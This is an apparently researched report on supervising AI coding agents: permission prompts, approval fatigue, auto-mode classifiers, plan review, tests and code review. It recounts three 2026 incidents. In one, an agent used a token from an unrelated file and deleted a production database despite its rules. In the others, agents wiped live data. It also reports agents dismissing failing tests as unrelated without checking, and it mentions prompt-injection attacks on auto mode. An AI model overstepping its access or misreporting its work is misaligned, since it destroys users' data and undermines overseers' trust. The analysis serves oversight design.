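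### Why do users reject more plans than permission prompts?

In figures Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users rejected 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to object to. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each of 16 separate decisions in a plan, they would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without reading any more carefully.

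A rejection rate doesn't show how many errors people catch. Suppose an agent asks permission 1,000 times, ten of the actions are dangerous, and the user rejects 30. The rejection rate is 3% whether the user caught all ten dangerous actions and refused 20 harmless ones, or refused 30 harmless actions and approved every dangerous one. Similarly, a user may reject a plan because it contains a mistake or because they have thought of something to add.

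Researchers have to plant errors to measure how many people catch. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with an agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these requests. The rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers protecting their own projects. Some of the decline may also reflect who the testers were, because people who click through prompts quickly see more of them. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

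### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one harmless action after another tend to stop reading the requests. Because of this approval fatigue, approval requests become a weaker safeguard the more often the agent makes them.

Many users go further and turn the prompts off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which amounts to allowing almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that automatic approval by the user had contributed to the trouble in 80.

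A user who approves the same kind of action fifty times may therefore be tired rather than satisfied. Salerno and colleagues warn that tools should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a tool that did so could give the agent permissions the user never meant to grant.

Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to keep developers from approving an agent's actions without looking closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code said they often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

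People do better when prompts are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who weren't software professionals supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

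| How the assistant got permission | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model removed eight prompts about harmless actions but kept the prompts for all seven unrequested actions. This didn't make people more likely to refuse the unrequested actions, though a session of 18 prompts may be too short to cause much fatigue.

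People in the third group could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Yan initially assigned people to groups at random but later recruited only for the third group, so its result is less certain.

Some approvals of unrequested actions were not mistakes. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many would presumably have been glad that it did.

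### How does automatic approval decide what needs a person?

Automatic approval tries to avoid fatigue by asking only about the few actions that could do real damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode sorts an agent's actions:

1. The harness allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also allows actions covered by the user's own rules, but ignores rules so broad that they would permit almost any command.
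2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the developer can review them later through version control.
3. A classifier judges everything else, including most shell commands. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the person.

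The classifier interprets the user's permission narrowly. If a user types "clean up old branches", the agent isn't allowed to delete branches on the shared server, because the user might have meant only the local ones. The classifier's input excludes the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

Anthropic made auto mode the default partly because it did better than people in the company's tests. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with 1,053 testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

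The other reason is that agents can work longer without interruption. Business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, though eager users may have adopted it first.

Auto mode still misses some dangerous actions. In Anthropic's test of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, an earlier version let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

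Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepted in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. His greater worry is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the agent in text it will read, such as a web page. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against the company's latest models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop, in which a software package includes instructions to run a second, malicious package before the tests. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

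Auto mode also does nothing about the `parse_date` mistake, because its second step lets the agent edit the function without any review.

### Does plan approval change the code?

A plan would at least show a developer that the agent intends to build on `parse_date`. But developers often read plans quickly. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans with little review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later or could undo it.

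Plans also tend not to state what they depend on. One interviewee received a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another interviewee said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". If a plan is worded confidently, a reviewer gets no hint that it might have missed such a constraint.

Felder and colleagues built a tool, Waypoint, to make an agent's plans easier to question. The agent has to list its assumptions and the evidence for each, the options it rejected, the sources it couldn't check, and the tests that will show whether the work is finished. The developer can reject an assumption or comment on any part of the plan.

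In the study, 16 developers each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager, using Waypoint for one and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. Agents then carried out all 32 plans with nobody intervening.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Developers' comments, questions and requests | 54 | 83 |
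| Of these, about what the software must do | 7 | 15 |
| Of these, about tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Commitments that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

A commitment here is a developer's request that was included in the accepted plan and that the researchers could check in the result. One developer wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with the time remaining shown, and the agent built this as asked. In a plan made without Waypoint, the agent had agreed to create one shared module to avoid changing 83 places separately. It created the module but used it in only one place, then changed the others one by one.

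This is the most direct evidence that a check-in changes an agent's work, since the agents followed 42 of the 51 commitments. It doesn't show that the changes made the software more correct, because all 32 implementations passed every test of the required features, but so did 16 that agents produced without a plan. The tests were also too weak to separate good work from bad. One agent passed them after finishing only the server side and leaving out the planned web and mobile changes.

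Waypoint's instructions to run the agreed checks and record the results during the work, rather than the review itself, may explain why its agents followed through better. Six of the seven broken commitments in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small steps.

Plan approval could probably do more for a team than the study shows, because none of the developers had seen Karakeep before and so they had no unwritten knowledge of it to contribute. However, developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan even though they didn't score significantly better on a quiz about the plan and the project, so a well-organised plan may increase confidence more than understanding.

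### Why do agents stop, and why do people interrupt them?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at these questions in Claude Code. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. A model read samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and grouped the reasons for stopping. The table shows the most common reasons.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
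|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
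| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The study groups missing context and ordinary corrections together as the most common reason for interrupting, so it doesn't show how often the agent could have found the missing fact in the files. But it does show people noticing a problem and supplying information the agent hadn't asked for.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for signs of trouble instead of approving each step. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction however they supervised it.

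This kind of supervision requires someone to watch the agent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when necessary. Most turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

People mostly decide what the agent should do and leave it to work out how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Whether to extend `parse_date` or use a library would count as a decision about how, so the agent would probably make it alone in a typical session.

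### How often do people push back?

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of sessions from open-source developers who had installed Entire, a tool that records what an agent does and links it to the resulting commits. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

In the study, Claude Code users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, meaning they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. They usually did this after the agent had finished its reply. In one session, a user pointed out that the agent had overlooked information already available from an online service. In another 4.5% of turns, users interrupted the agent while it was working.

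The pushback figure is approximate. A language model labelled the messages, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human judges 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback. The figure also includes users who changed their minds, as well as those responding to the agent's mistakes.

Interruptions were unusually common after an agent presented a finished plan. This step made up 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. This fits the high rejection rate for plans in Anthropic's data, but the logs may record some rejected plans as interruptions, so the two figures may partly measure the same behaviour.

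Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% survived into commits. People deleted most of the rest, and agents rewrote some of it. The share was 44.3% in the first version of the dataset, from April 2026, but the mix of projects and agents also changed, so the agents may not have improved that much. The true share may be lower than 59.4%, because the data omits sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the work. Developers also delete code for many reasons, such as when they only wanted to try something out.

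### Do agents ask often or rarely?

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, however, Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

The difference seems to be mainly in the questions, since the interruption rates are similar (5% to 9% of turns in Anthropic's data and 4.5% in SWE-chat). Part of it may come from how the researchers counted questions. Baumann and colleagues appear to have counted uses of Claude Code's built-in question tool, which shows the user a list of options. They would then have missed questions the agent typed at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic had a model read the sessions and judge why the agent had stopped, which could pick up questions in any form.

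The users also differed. Anthropic sampled from everyone who used Claude Code interactively, including beginners, whose vague requests may call for more questions. SWE-chat covers 589 early adopters who were willing to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes Entire. The most common type of user in SWE-chat gives precise instructions and corrects small details, which would give the agent less to ask about.

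The two datasets barely overlap in time, since Anthropic's ends in early 2026 and SWE-chat runs from January to September. But the rate of questions in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable over those months, so newer models and settings probably explain little of the gap. Someone could settle much of this by applying Anthropic's method to the public SWE-chat sessions.

Neither study shows whether the agent asked questions at the right moments. An agent that asked in 3% of turns could have asked every question that mattered, though the amount of pushback makes this unlikely.

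### The missing experiment

No published study has assigned check-ins at random to developers working on their own projects. Experiments with simulated users control when the agent can ask, but a language model plays the user. Yan's study used real participants but a simulated task. *Wink* (2026) tested corrections during real work in a company's coding tool with thousands of users, but the corrections came from a second agent, which also wouldn't know things the developers learned outside the project's files, such as what was said in a meeting.

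A suitable experiment would take tasks that a team already planned to give to agents and randomly assign each one to an arrangement such as plan approval, questions only, or no check-ins. It would record how many minutes developers spent on each arrangement and how much of the work the team later had to redo. It would need to run for months, because developers take time to tire of approving things, and a team may not discover that an agent built on the wrong function until they try to delete that function.

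## What does review of the finished work catch, and what does it miss?

An agent's finished work may go through four checks: the agent's own tests, the project's existing tests, a review by another model and a review by a person. All four can catch programming errors. A misunderstanding about the project is harder to catch, because whoever writes the tests or reviews the work has to know something the agent didn't, or at least read the same information differently. Often only a person on the team has that knowledge.

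### The agent's own tests

When an agent runs its own tests, it learns how the code behaves, but it also chose what the tests expect. Suppose the agent in the late-parcel example decides that a parcel is late two days after its promised date, while the team counts working days. The agent writes a test that expects a parcel promised for Friday to be late on Monday, though by the team's rule it isn't late until Tuesday. The test passes because the code contains the same mistake. If a developer later corrects the code, the test will fail, making the correction look like a mistake. Kimi K3's test in RepoClean had the same flaw, since it confirmed that a method was gone when the program still needed it.

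*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such tests can be trusted. Ten agents built 73 features in stages, and each stage extended the agent's own earlier code. The agent got a written specification for each stage. The researchers then ran hidden tests without telling the agent the results.

| Result of the agent's own last test | Stages whose new behaviour passed the hidden tests |
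|---|---|
| Any result, or no test | 50.4% |
| Passed | 52.7% |
| Failed | 45.2% |
| Passed, and the previous stage was correct | 71.3% |
| Passed, but the previous stage was wrong | 24.5% |

A pass in the agent's own tests was therefore weak evidence that the work was right. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its changes or had existed before them. It had checked this by running the test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

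Missing information doesn't explain most of these mistakes. In 239 stages, the agent started from correct code and its tests covered every listed requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. Over half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification. Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 60 such conflicts between the agent's tests and the hidden tests. In 34 cases, a specification stated the expected behaviour outright. The behaviour followed from the specifications in another 12 and from the existing code in the remaining 14. A second reader with the same documents could have caught these mistakes.

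Tests can also be too weak to detect broken code. In one SWE Atlas task, Raghavendra and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to test a function that processes incoming mail. They then replaced the function with one that does nothing and returns zero. GPT-5.4's test still passed because it used only messages that the program had already seen, for which doing nothing is correct. A better test would have used unread messages and checked that the function marked them as read.

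People write weak tests too. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests written by agents and people in open-source projects and found that agents used weak checks only somewhat more often.

### The project's existing tests

A project's existing tests record what earlier developers expected, which may include things the agent didn't know. They are good at showing that a change has broken something. Of Wang and colleagues' runs that produced a working feature, only 3.3% failed the tests of older behaviour.

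Independent tests and real use can also expose gaps in new work. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an agent-written version of `make`, a tool for building software. It passed all of the agents' tests but could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed many missing features, which took about another week to fix.

However, existing tests can give the wrong result for new work. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is equally good. Tests also rarely check whether the code follows the project's conventions.

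### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

METR (2026) measured the gap between passing tests and being acceptable to a project. It hired four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models had written these pull requests, which covered 95 issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them who had written what.

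The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its work accepted, for example, had an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, agents' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test pass rates. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that pass the tests.

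Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each refusal:

- **Core functionality:** the change didn't resolve the issue, or it had bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the change damaged something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the code was, for example, too long or didn't follow the project's standards.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but reviewers still rejected much of the additional passing work for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

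Failing test results were more reliable than passing ones. METR also had maintainers review 31 pull requests that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

The study doesn't show how many refusals came from missing project knowledge. Someone who knew the team's standards could have prevented some of them, but others were ordinary bugs. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller now.

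### Review by another model

A second model reviewing the work starts without the first model's conversation, so it won't necessarily make the same assumptions. But it is usually given only the pull request and perhaps the rest of the repository. Both models lack any information the team hasn't written down.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 old pull requests that had each introduced a bug somebody later reported. The reviewers saw the pull request but not the bug report. The best two systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that judges a reviewer by how sensible its comments look could therefore badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

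The benchmark excludes the hardest cases for an AI reviewer, because a model first removed bugs that nobody could recognise without outside knowledge. Finding a third of the remaining bugs is still useful, because the projects had merged all of these pull requests and any review that took place had missed the bugs.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared eight models with human reviewers on 350 pull requests. Given the changed lines and a short summary, the models found 15% to 31% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised. They did worse when given more of the surrounding code. But the prompts held at most about 2,500 tokens and the models couldn't search the project themselves, so this result doesn't show that context is useless to a reviewer.

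#### How often do developers act on the comments?

Two independent studies of open-source projects report seemingly conflicting results on how often developers act on AI reviewers' feedback. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by AI reviewers and found that developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that projects adopted only 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested.

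Most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the merged code had moved closer to it, so their count leaves out complaints that developers agreed with but fixed another way. The share of comments that led to some improvement is probably in between.

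The reviewers in both studies worked on live pull requests, so they knew the intended behaviour only as far as the developers had described it. This seems to have affected their comments. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment. The developers' most common objection, made in 112, was that the code was intentional. In one case, the reviewer complained that an alert took too long to disappear, and the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. Another 67 comments were incorrect.

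Human reviewers more often add project knowledge that an AI reviewer lacks, such as a class's new name or a local convention. In Zhong and colleagues' data, projects adopted 75.8% of the human suggestions that passed on such knowledge, and AI reviewers rarely made suggestions of this kind. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or proposed improvements, whereas people also asked questions, such as why a change removed a particular test credential.

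#### False alarms

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently judged correct code to be wrong, even though they were given the requirements. More elaborate prompts could make them even more critical.

Asking more models may not help, because they can share the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some assigned to argue against the finding, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single practical test showed the flaw didn't exist.

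#### Comparing the change with the request

At Meta, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, built a system called ARCTIC that looks for differences between what a developer wanted and what the agent did:

1. A model infers the developer's intent from the conversation with the agent, any plans, and linked tasks. It doesn't see the code.
2. Another model describes the code change in words, without seeing the conversation.
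3. A third step compares the two and scores the drift, meaning instructions the agent didn't follow and risky changes that nobody requested.

The drift scores agreed closely with human judgements on 118 changes. Meta also reports that showing developers the scores reduced misalignment by 5.76 points, but this is the company's own figure and the rollout wasn't fully randomised.

ARCTIC can catch an agent that ignores its instructions. It would probably find nothing wrong with the `parse_date` change, since the developer asked for European dates and the agent added them.

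### Review by a person

A colleague may know about Monday's meeting, a customer who relies on an odd behaviour, or a solution the team rejected last year. Review has long been a way to share such knowledge. In a 2013 study at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird found that developers mainly wanted review to find defects, but it produced fewer defect reports than they expected. Review also spread knowledge, kept the team aware of changes and led to better solutions. Zhong and colleagues used the study's nine categories of review feedback, which include understanding, testing and knowledge transfer.

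The knowledge helps only if somebody looks at the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub in its first two months, and that most pull requests by agents get no review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which other agents did much of the reviewing that took place. When people took part, they were often steering the agent rather than independently checking its work.

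These figures come from public projects, many of which have no duty to review anything. Companies may be stricter. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code and that engineers reviewed and approved it. Still, Maddila and colleagues write that agents produce more than traditional peer review can handle.

People also seem to review agents' code differently. In Zhong and colleagues' data, human reviewers were trying to understand the code in 31% of their comments on people's code, but in only 17% of their comments on agents' code. Perhaps they expect to learn less by asking an agent why it did something. Conversations about agents' code were also 11.8% longer. In one, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then said it couldn't. The reviewer wished it had said so before offering.

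None of these studies measured how many mistakes people miss as the volume of work to review grows. The evidence of overload is mostly about whether review happens at all.

### How the form of the work affects review

#### Small, separate commits

Agents often deliver one large change that mixes several purposes, so a reviewer has to work out which lines are meant to change the software's behaviour and which only tidy the code. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment by Tao and Kim in which people answered questions about a mixed change more accurately when they saw it divided into groups of related edits.

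In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether agents can make this division. They took 800 series of commits from ten Python projects, combined each series into one change, and asked agents to split it up again. One change mixed a fix for a timeout bug, a reorganisation of the code that reads command options, and a new version number. The timeout fix was spread over several files, one of which also contained unrelated tidying.

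The researchers scored how closely each agent's grouping matched the developers', where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance.

| Method | Agreement with the developers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.46 |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.43 |
| One commit per file, with no model | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 0.31 |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 0.29 |

Nearly all the proposed commits could be applied in order, so the difficulty was in grouping the edits. Agents tended to combine unrelated edits in the same file, or to put a test with the nearest edit instead of the one it tested.

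The scores probably understate how useful the better results are, because developers can reasonably divide the same change in different ways. In 151 of the changes, Lin and colleagues also undid commits one at a time to see which tests failed. With GPT-5.4's grouping, 91.7% of the failures could be traced to a single commit, compared with 92.2% with the developers' own. No reviewers took part, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the agents' commits make mistakes easier to spot.

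Splitting a change into separate commits can help with repairs after a mistake has got through. Jiang, Kim and colleagues split up 453 agent-written changes that had broken existing tests, so that the code still ran after every commit. They then had two other agents fix the damage. Splitting the changes raised one agent's success rate from 26.9% to 31.3% and the other's from 30.8% to 36.0%, though some of the gain may have come from also telling the agents which commit had probably caused the failure.

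#### Stated assumptions

Even a short, tidy change can hide the agent's assumptions. Jarmak describes a reviewer who sees a compact change that passes all its tests but can't know whether it shows the riskiest decisions. In the late-parcel example, the agent could write "I counted a parcel as late after two calendar days" at the top of its pull request. A colleague could then correct the rule in seconds, without needing to notice it in the code.

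As the test of the CONTRA plugin showed, agents leave many such decisions out of their own accounts of the work. There is little evidence yet on how many more mistakes reviewers catch when they get a list of these decisions, and they might not read a long one.

#### Diagrams of structural change

Sahni and colleagues built Rasoi, a tool that maps the software's parts and connections after each change an agent makes. The map marks what the agent added, modified or removed, and a developer can zoom in from the whole system to individual components. Twelve developers used Rasoi on their own projects for a week.

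The maps showed several mistakes that are hard to see when reading code line by line. One developer had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust, and a deletion mark on the map showed that the agent had removed a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to divide the code into modules, but the map showed no new parts, and the program was broken when the developer ran it. A third found that an agent had extended a machine-learning project without updating the scripts that load and evaluate the model.

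Ten of the twelve developers said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the software, and only two said it increased their trust in the agent. That seems a good result for a review tool, but the study had no comparison group and didn't count the mistakes that developers missed. People can also become more confident without understanding more, as may have happened with Waypoint's plans.

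### Which mistakes are expensive to find in review?

Many mistakes take little more work to fix in review than they would have earlier. If an agent forgets to handle an empty list or picks a confusing name, a reviewer can point it out and the agent can correct a few lines. Asking about every detail like this in advance would waste people's time, and nobody would think to ask about most of them.

Mistakes about what to build, or what to build on, can cause further errors because later work depends on them. In FeatureArc, agents got the new behaviour right in 70.2% of stages that followed a correct stage, but only 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, they didn't notice the earlier error. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with the whole feature working. A review after each stage might have stopped some of these errors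 from spreading, but the study didn't test that.

No study has compared the effort of settling the same point through an early question and through a late review, but the late-parcel example suggests that the difference can be large. Answering "Do weekends count?" before the work starts takes a few seconds. In review, somebody has to notice the wrong rule, and the agent has to change both the code and the test written to match it. After the merge, the shop may also have to apologise to customers.

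Review may not catch the `parse_date` mistake unless the reviewer was at Monday's meeting. If the mistake got through, the team would have thirteen uses of the function to replace the following week instead of eleven.

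## What should an agent do when nobody can answer?

An agent that needs an answer and can't get one can guess, wait, or carry on in a way that somebody can undo later. The third option usually wastes the least time and work, as long as the undo really works. In three widely reported incidents of 2026, agents destroyed live data that they had apparently taken for something disposable, and in two of them the same action also affected the backups.

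### Three deletions in 2026

#### PocketOS, April

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The founder describes what happened next in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found a token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. With that token, it deleted the live database in nine seconds with a single request.

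When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume. A model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it may not describe what led to the deletion. But the agent evidently didn't know that the volume held live data, and it could probably have looked this up. Railway's documentation also warned that deleting a volume through its API was permanent. A Railway employee quoted the warning in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that a user had lost in the same way on 13 April.

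Crane and Railway disagree about some of the details. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions, and that the backups were deleted with the volume, so the newest usable one was three months old. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, although the set-up process didn't make this obvious. Abdelwahab also wrote that Railway kept off-site backups that customers couldn't see, and that it recovered all the data.

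Crane's post came before the recovery, which helps explain why news reports conflict. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) reports that the company got its data back but also quotes Crane's statement that three months of reservations were gone. Mallett also wrongly writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is another company's product and was using Anthropic's model.

A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, and so would a delay before deletion. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. A written rule did not prevent the deletion. The agent had instructions not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked, and it later listed this among the rules it had violated.

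#### A live database in the wrong field, July

In July, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal website and let it fix problems by itself. The agent wiped the database within ten minutes, according to the developer's post, which is quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

The agent was using Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure. To plan a change, the version of Prisma in use first emptied a disposable "shadow" database, then replayed all earlier changes in it. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead of a disposable one. Prisma then reset all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated list of changes, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov's 2026 report on the Russian site SecurityLab. The developer's site lost its user records,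 its reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

The agent may not have known that Prisma empties a shadow database, or it may not have realised that this address was the live one. It could have checked both. Madden (2026) points out in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on the company's blog, that Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the shadow and live databases. But the name of the command the agent ran, `prisma migrate diff`, suggests that it only compares things, and Prisma empties the shadow database without a confirmation prompt.

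Madden blames the tool and says that Prisma 8 no longer needs a shadow database. Antipov puts more of the blame on the agent's access. Madden has a product to promote, but both explanations can be right. A safer tool would have prevented this accident, and a separate test database would have prevented it and many others.

#### 48,218 files behind links, September

The third developer, whom the agent addressed as Craig, was using Claude Code on Windows to repair software that analyses stock options. Craig had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something"). The first ten of eleven tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

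Antipov (2026) explains in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project. In 103 seconds it deleted 7,332 files from the mirror and 48,218 from the live project. It also damaged the project's Git history, and Craig had no other up-to-date copy.

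These figures come from Craig, and nobody has confirmed them independently. The original Reddit post is no longer online, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

The agent didn't know that some of the folders were links, but it could have found out. Windows marks these links, called junctions, and a script can check for the mark before entering a folder. A trial run that only counted the files would have found more than seven times as many as the mirror contained. A backup the script couldn't reach would have made the mistake much less serious.

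#### What the three cases have in common

In all three cases, the agent could have found the missing fact without asking anyone, unlike the team's unwritten decision to delete `parse_date`. Someone also seems to have been available, but the agents didn't ask because they saw no reason to. An agent working overnight would miss the problem in the same way. These three famous accidents don't show how often this happens, because cases where an agent checked first don't get reported.

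### Guess, wait or work reversibly?

An agent that notices a gap in what it knows can compare its options by their expected loss, which is the average loss each would cause if the same situation came up many times.

Suppose the agent in the late-parcel example is working at midnight and can't determine whether weekends count. It estimates a 20% chance that its best guess is wrong. If it guesses wrong and the feature goes live, the team will spend 10 hours on repairs and apologies. If it waits for an answer, the team loses 3 hours. It could also put the rule in a settings file and leave the emails switched off. This takes an extra 15 minutes, and if the rule turns out to be wrong, a developer needs an hour to correct it in the morning.

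| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 20% × 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Wait until morning | 3 hours, whatever the answer is | 3 hours |
| Build a reversible version | 0.25 hours + 20% × 1 hour | 0.45 hours |

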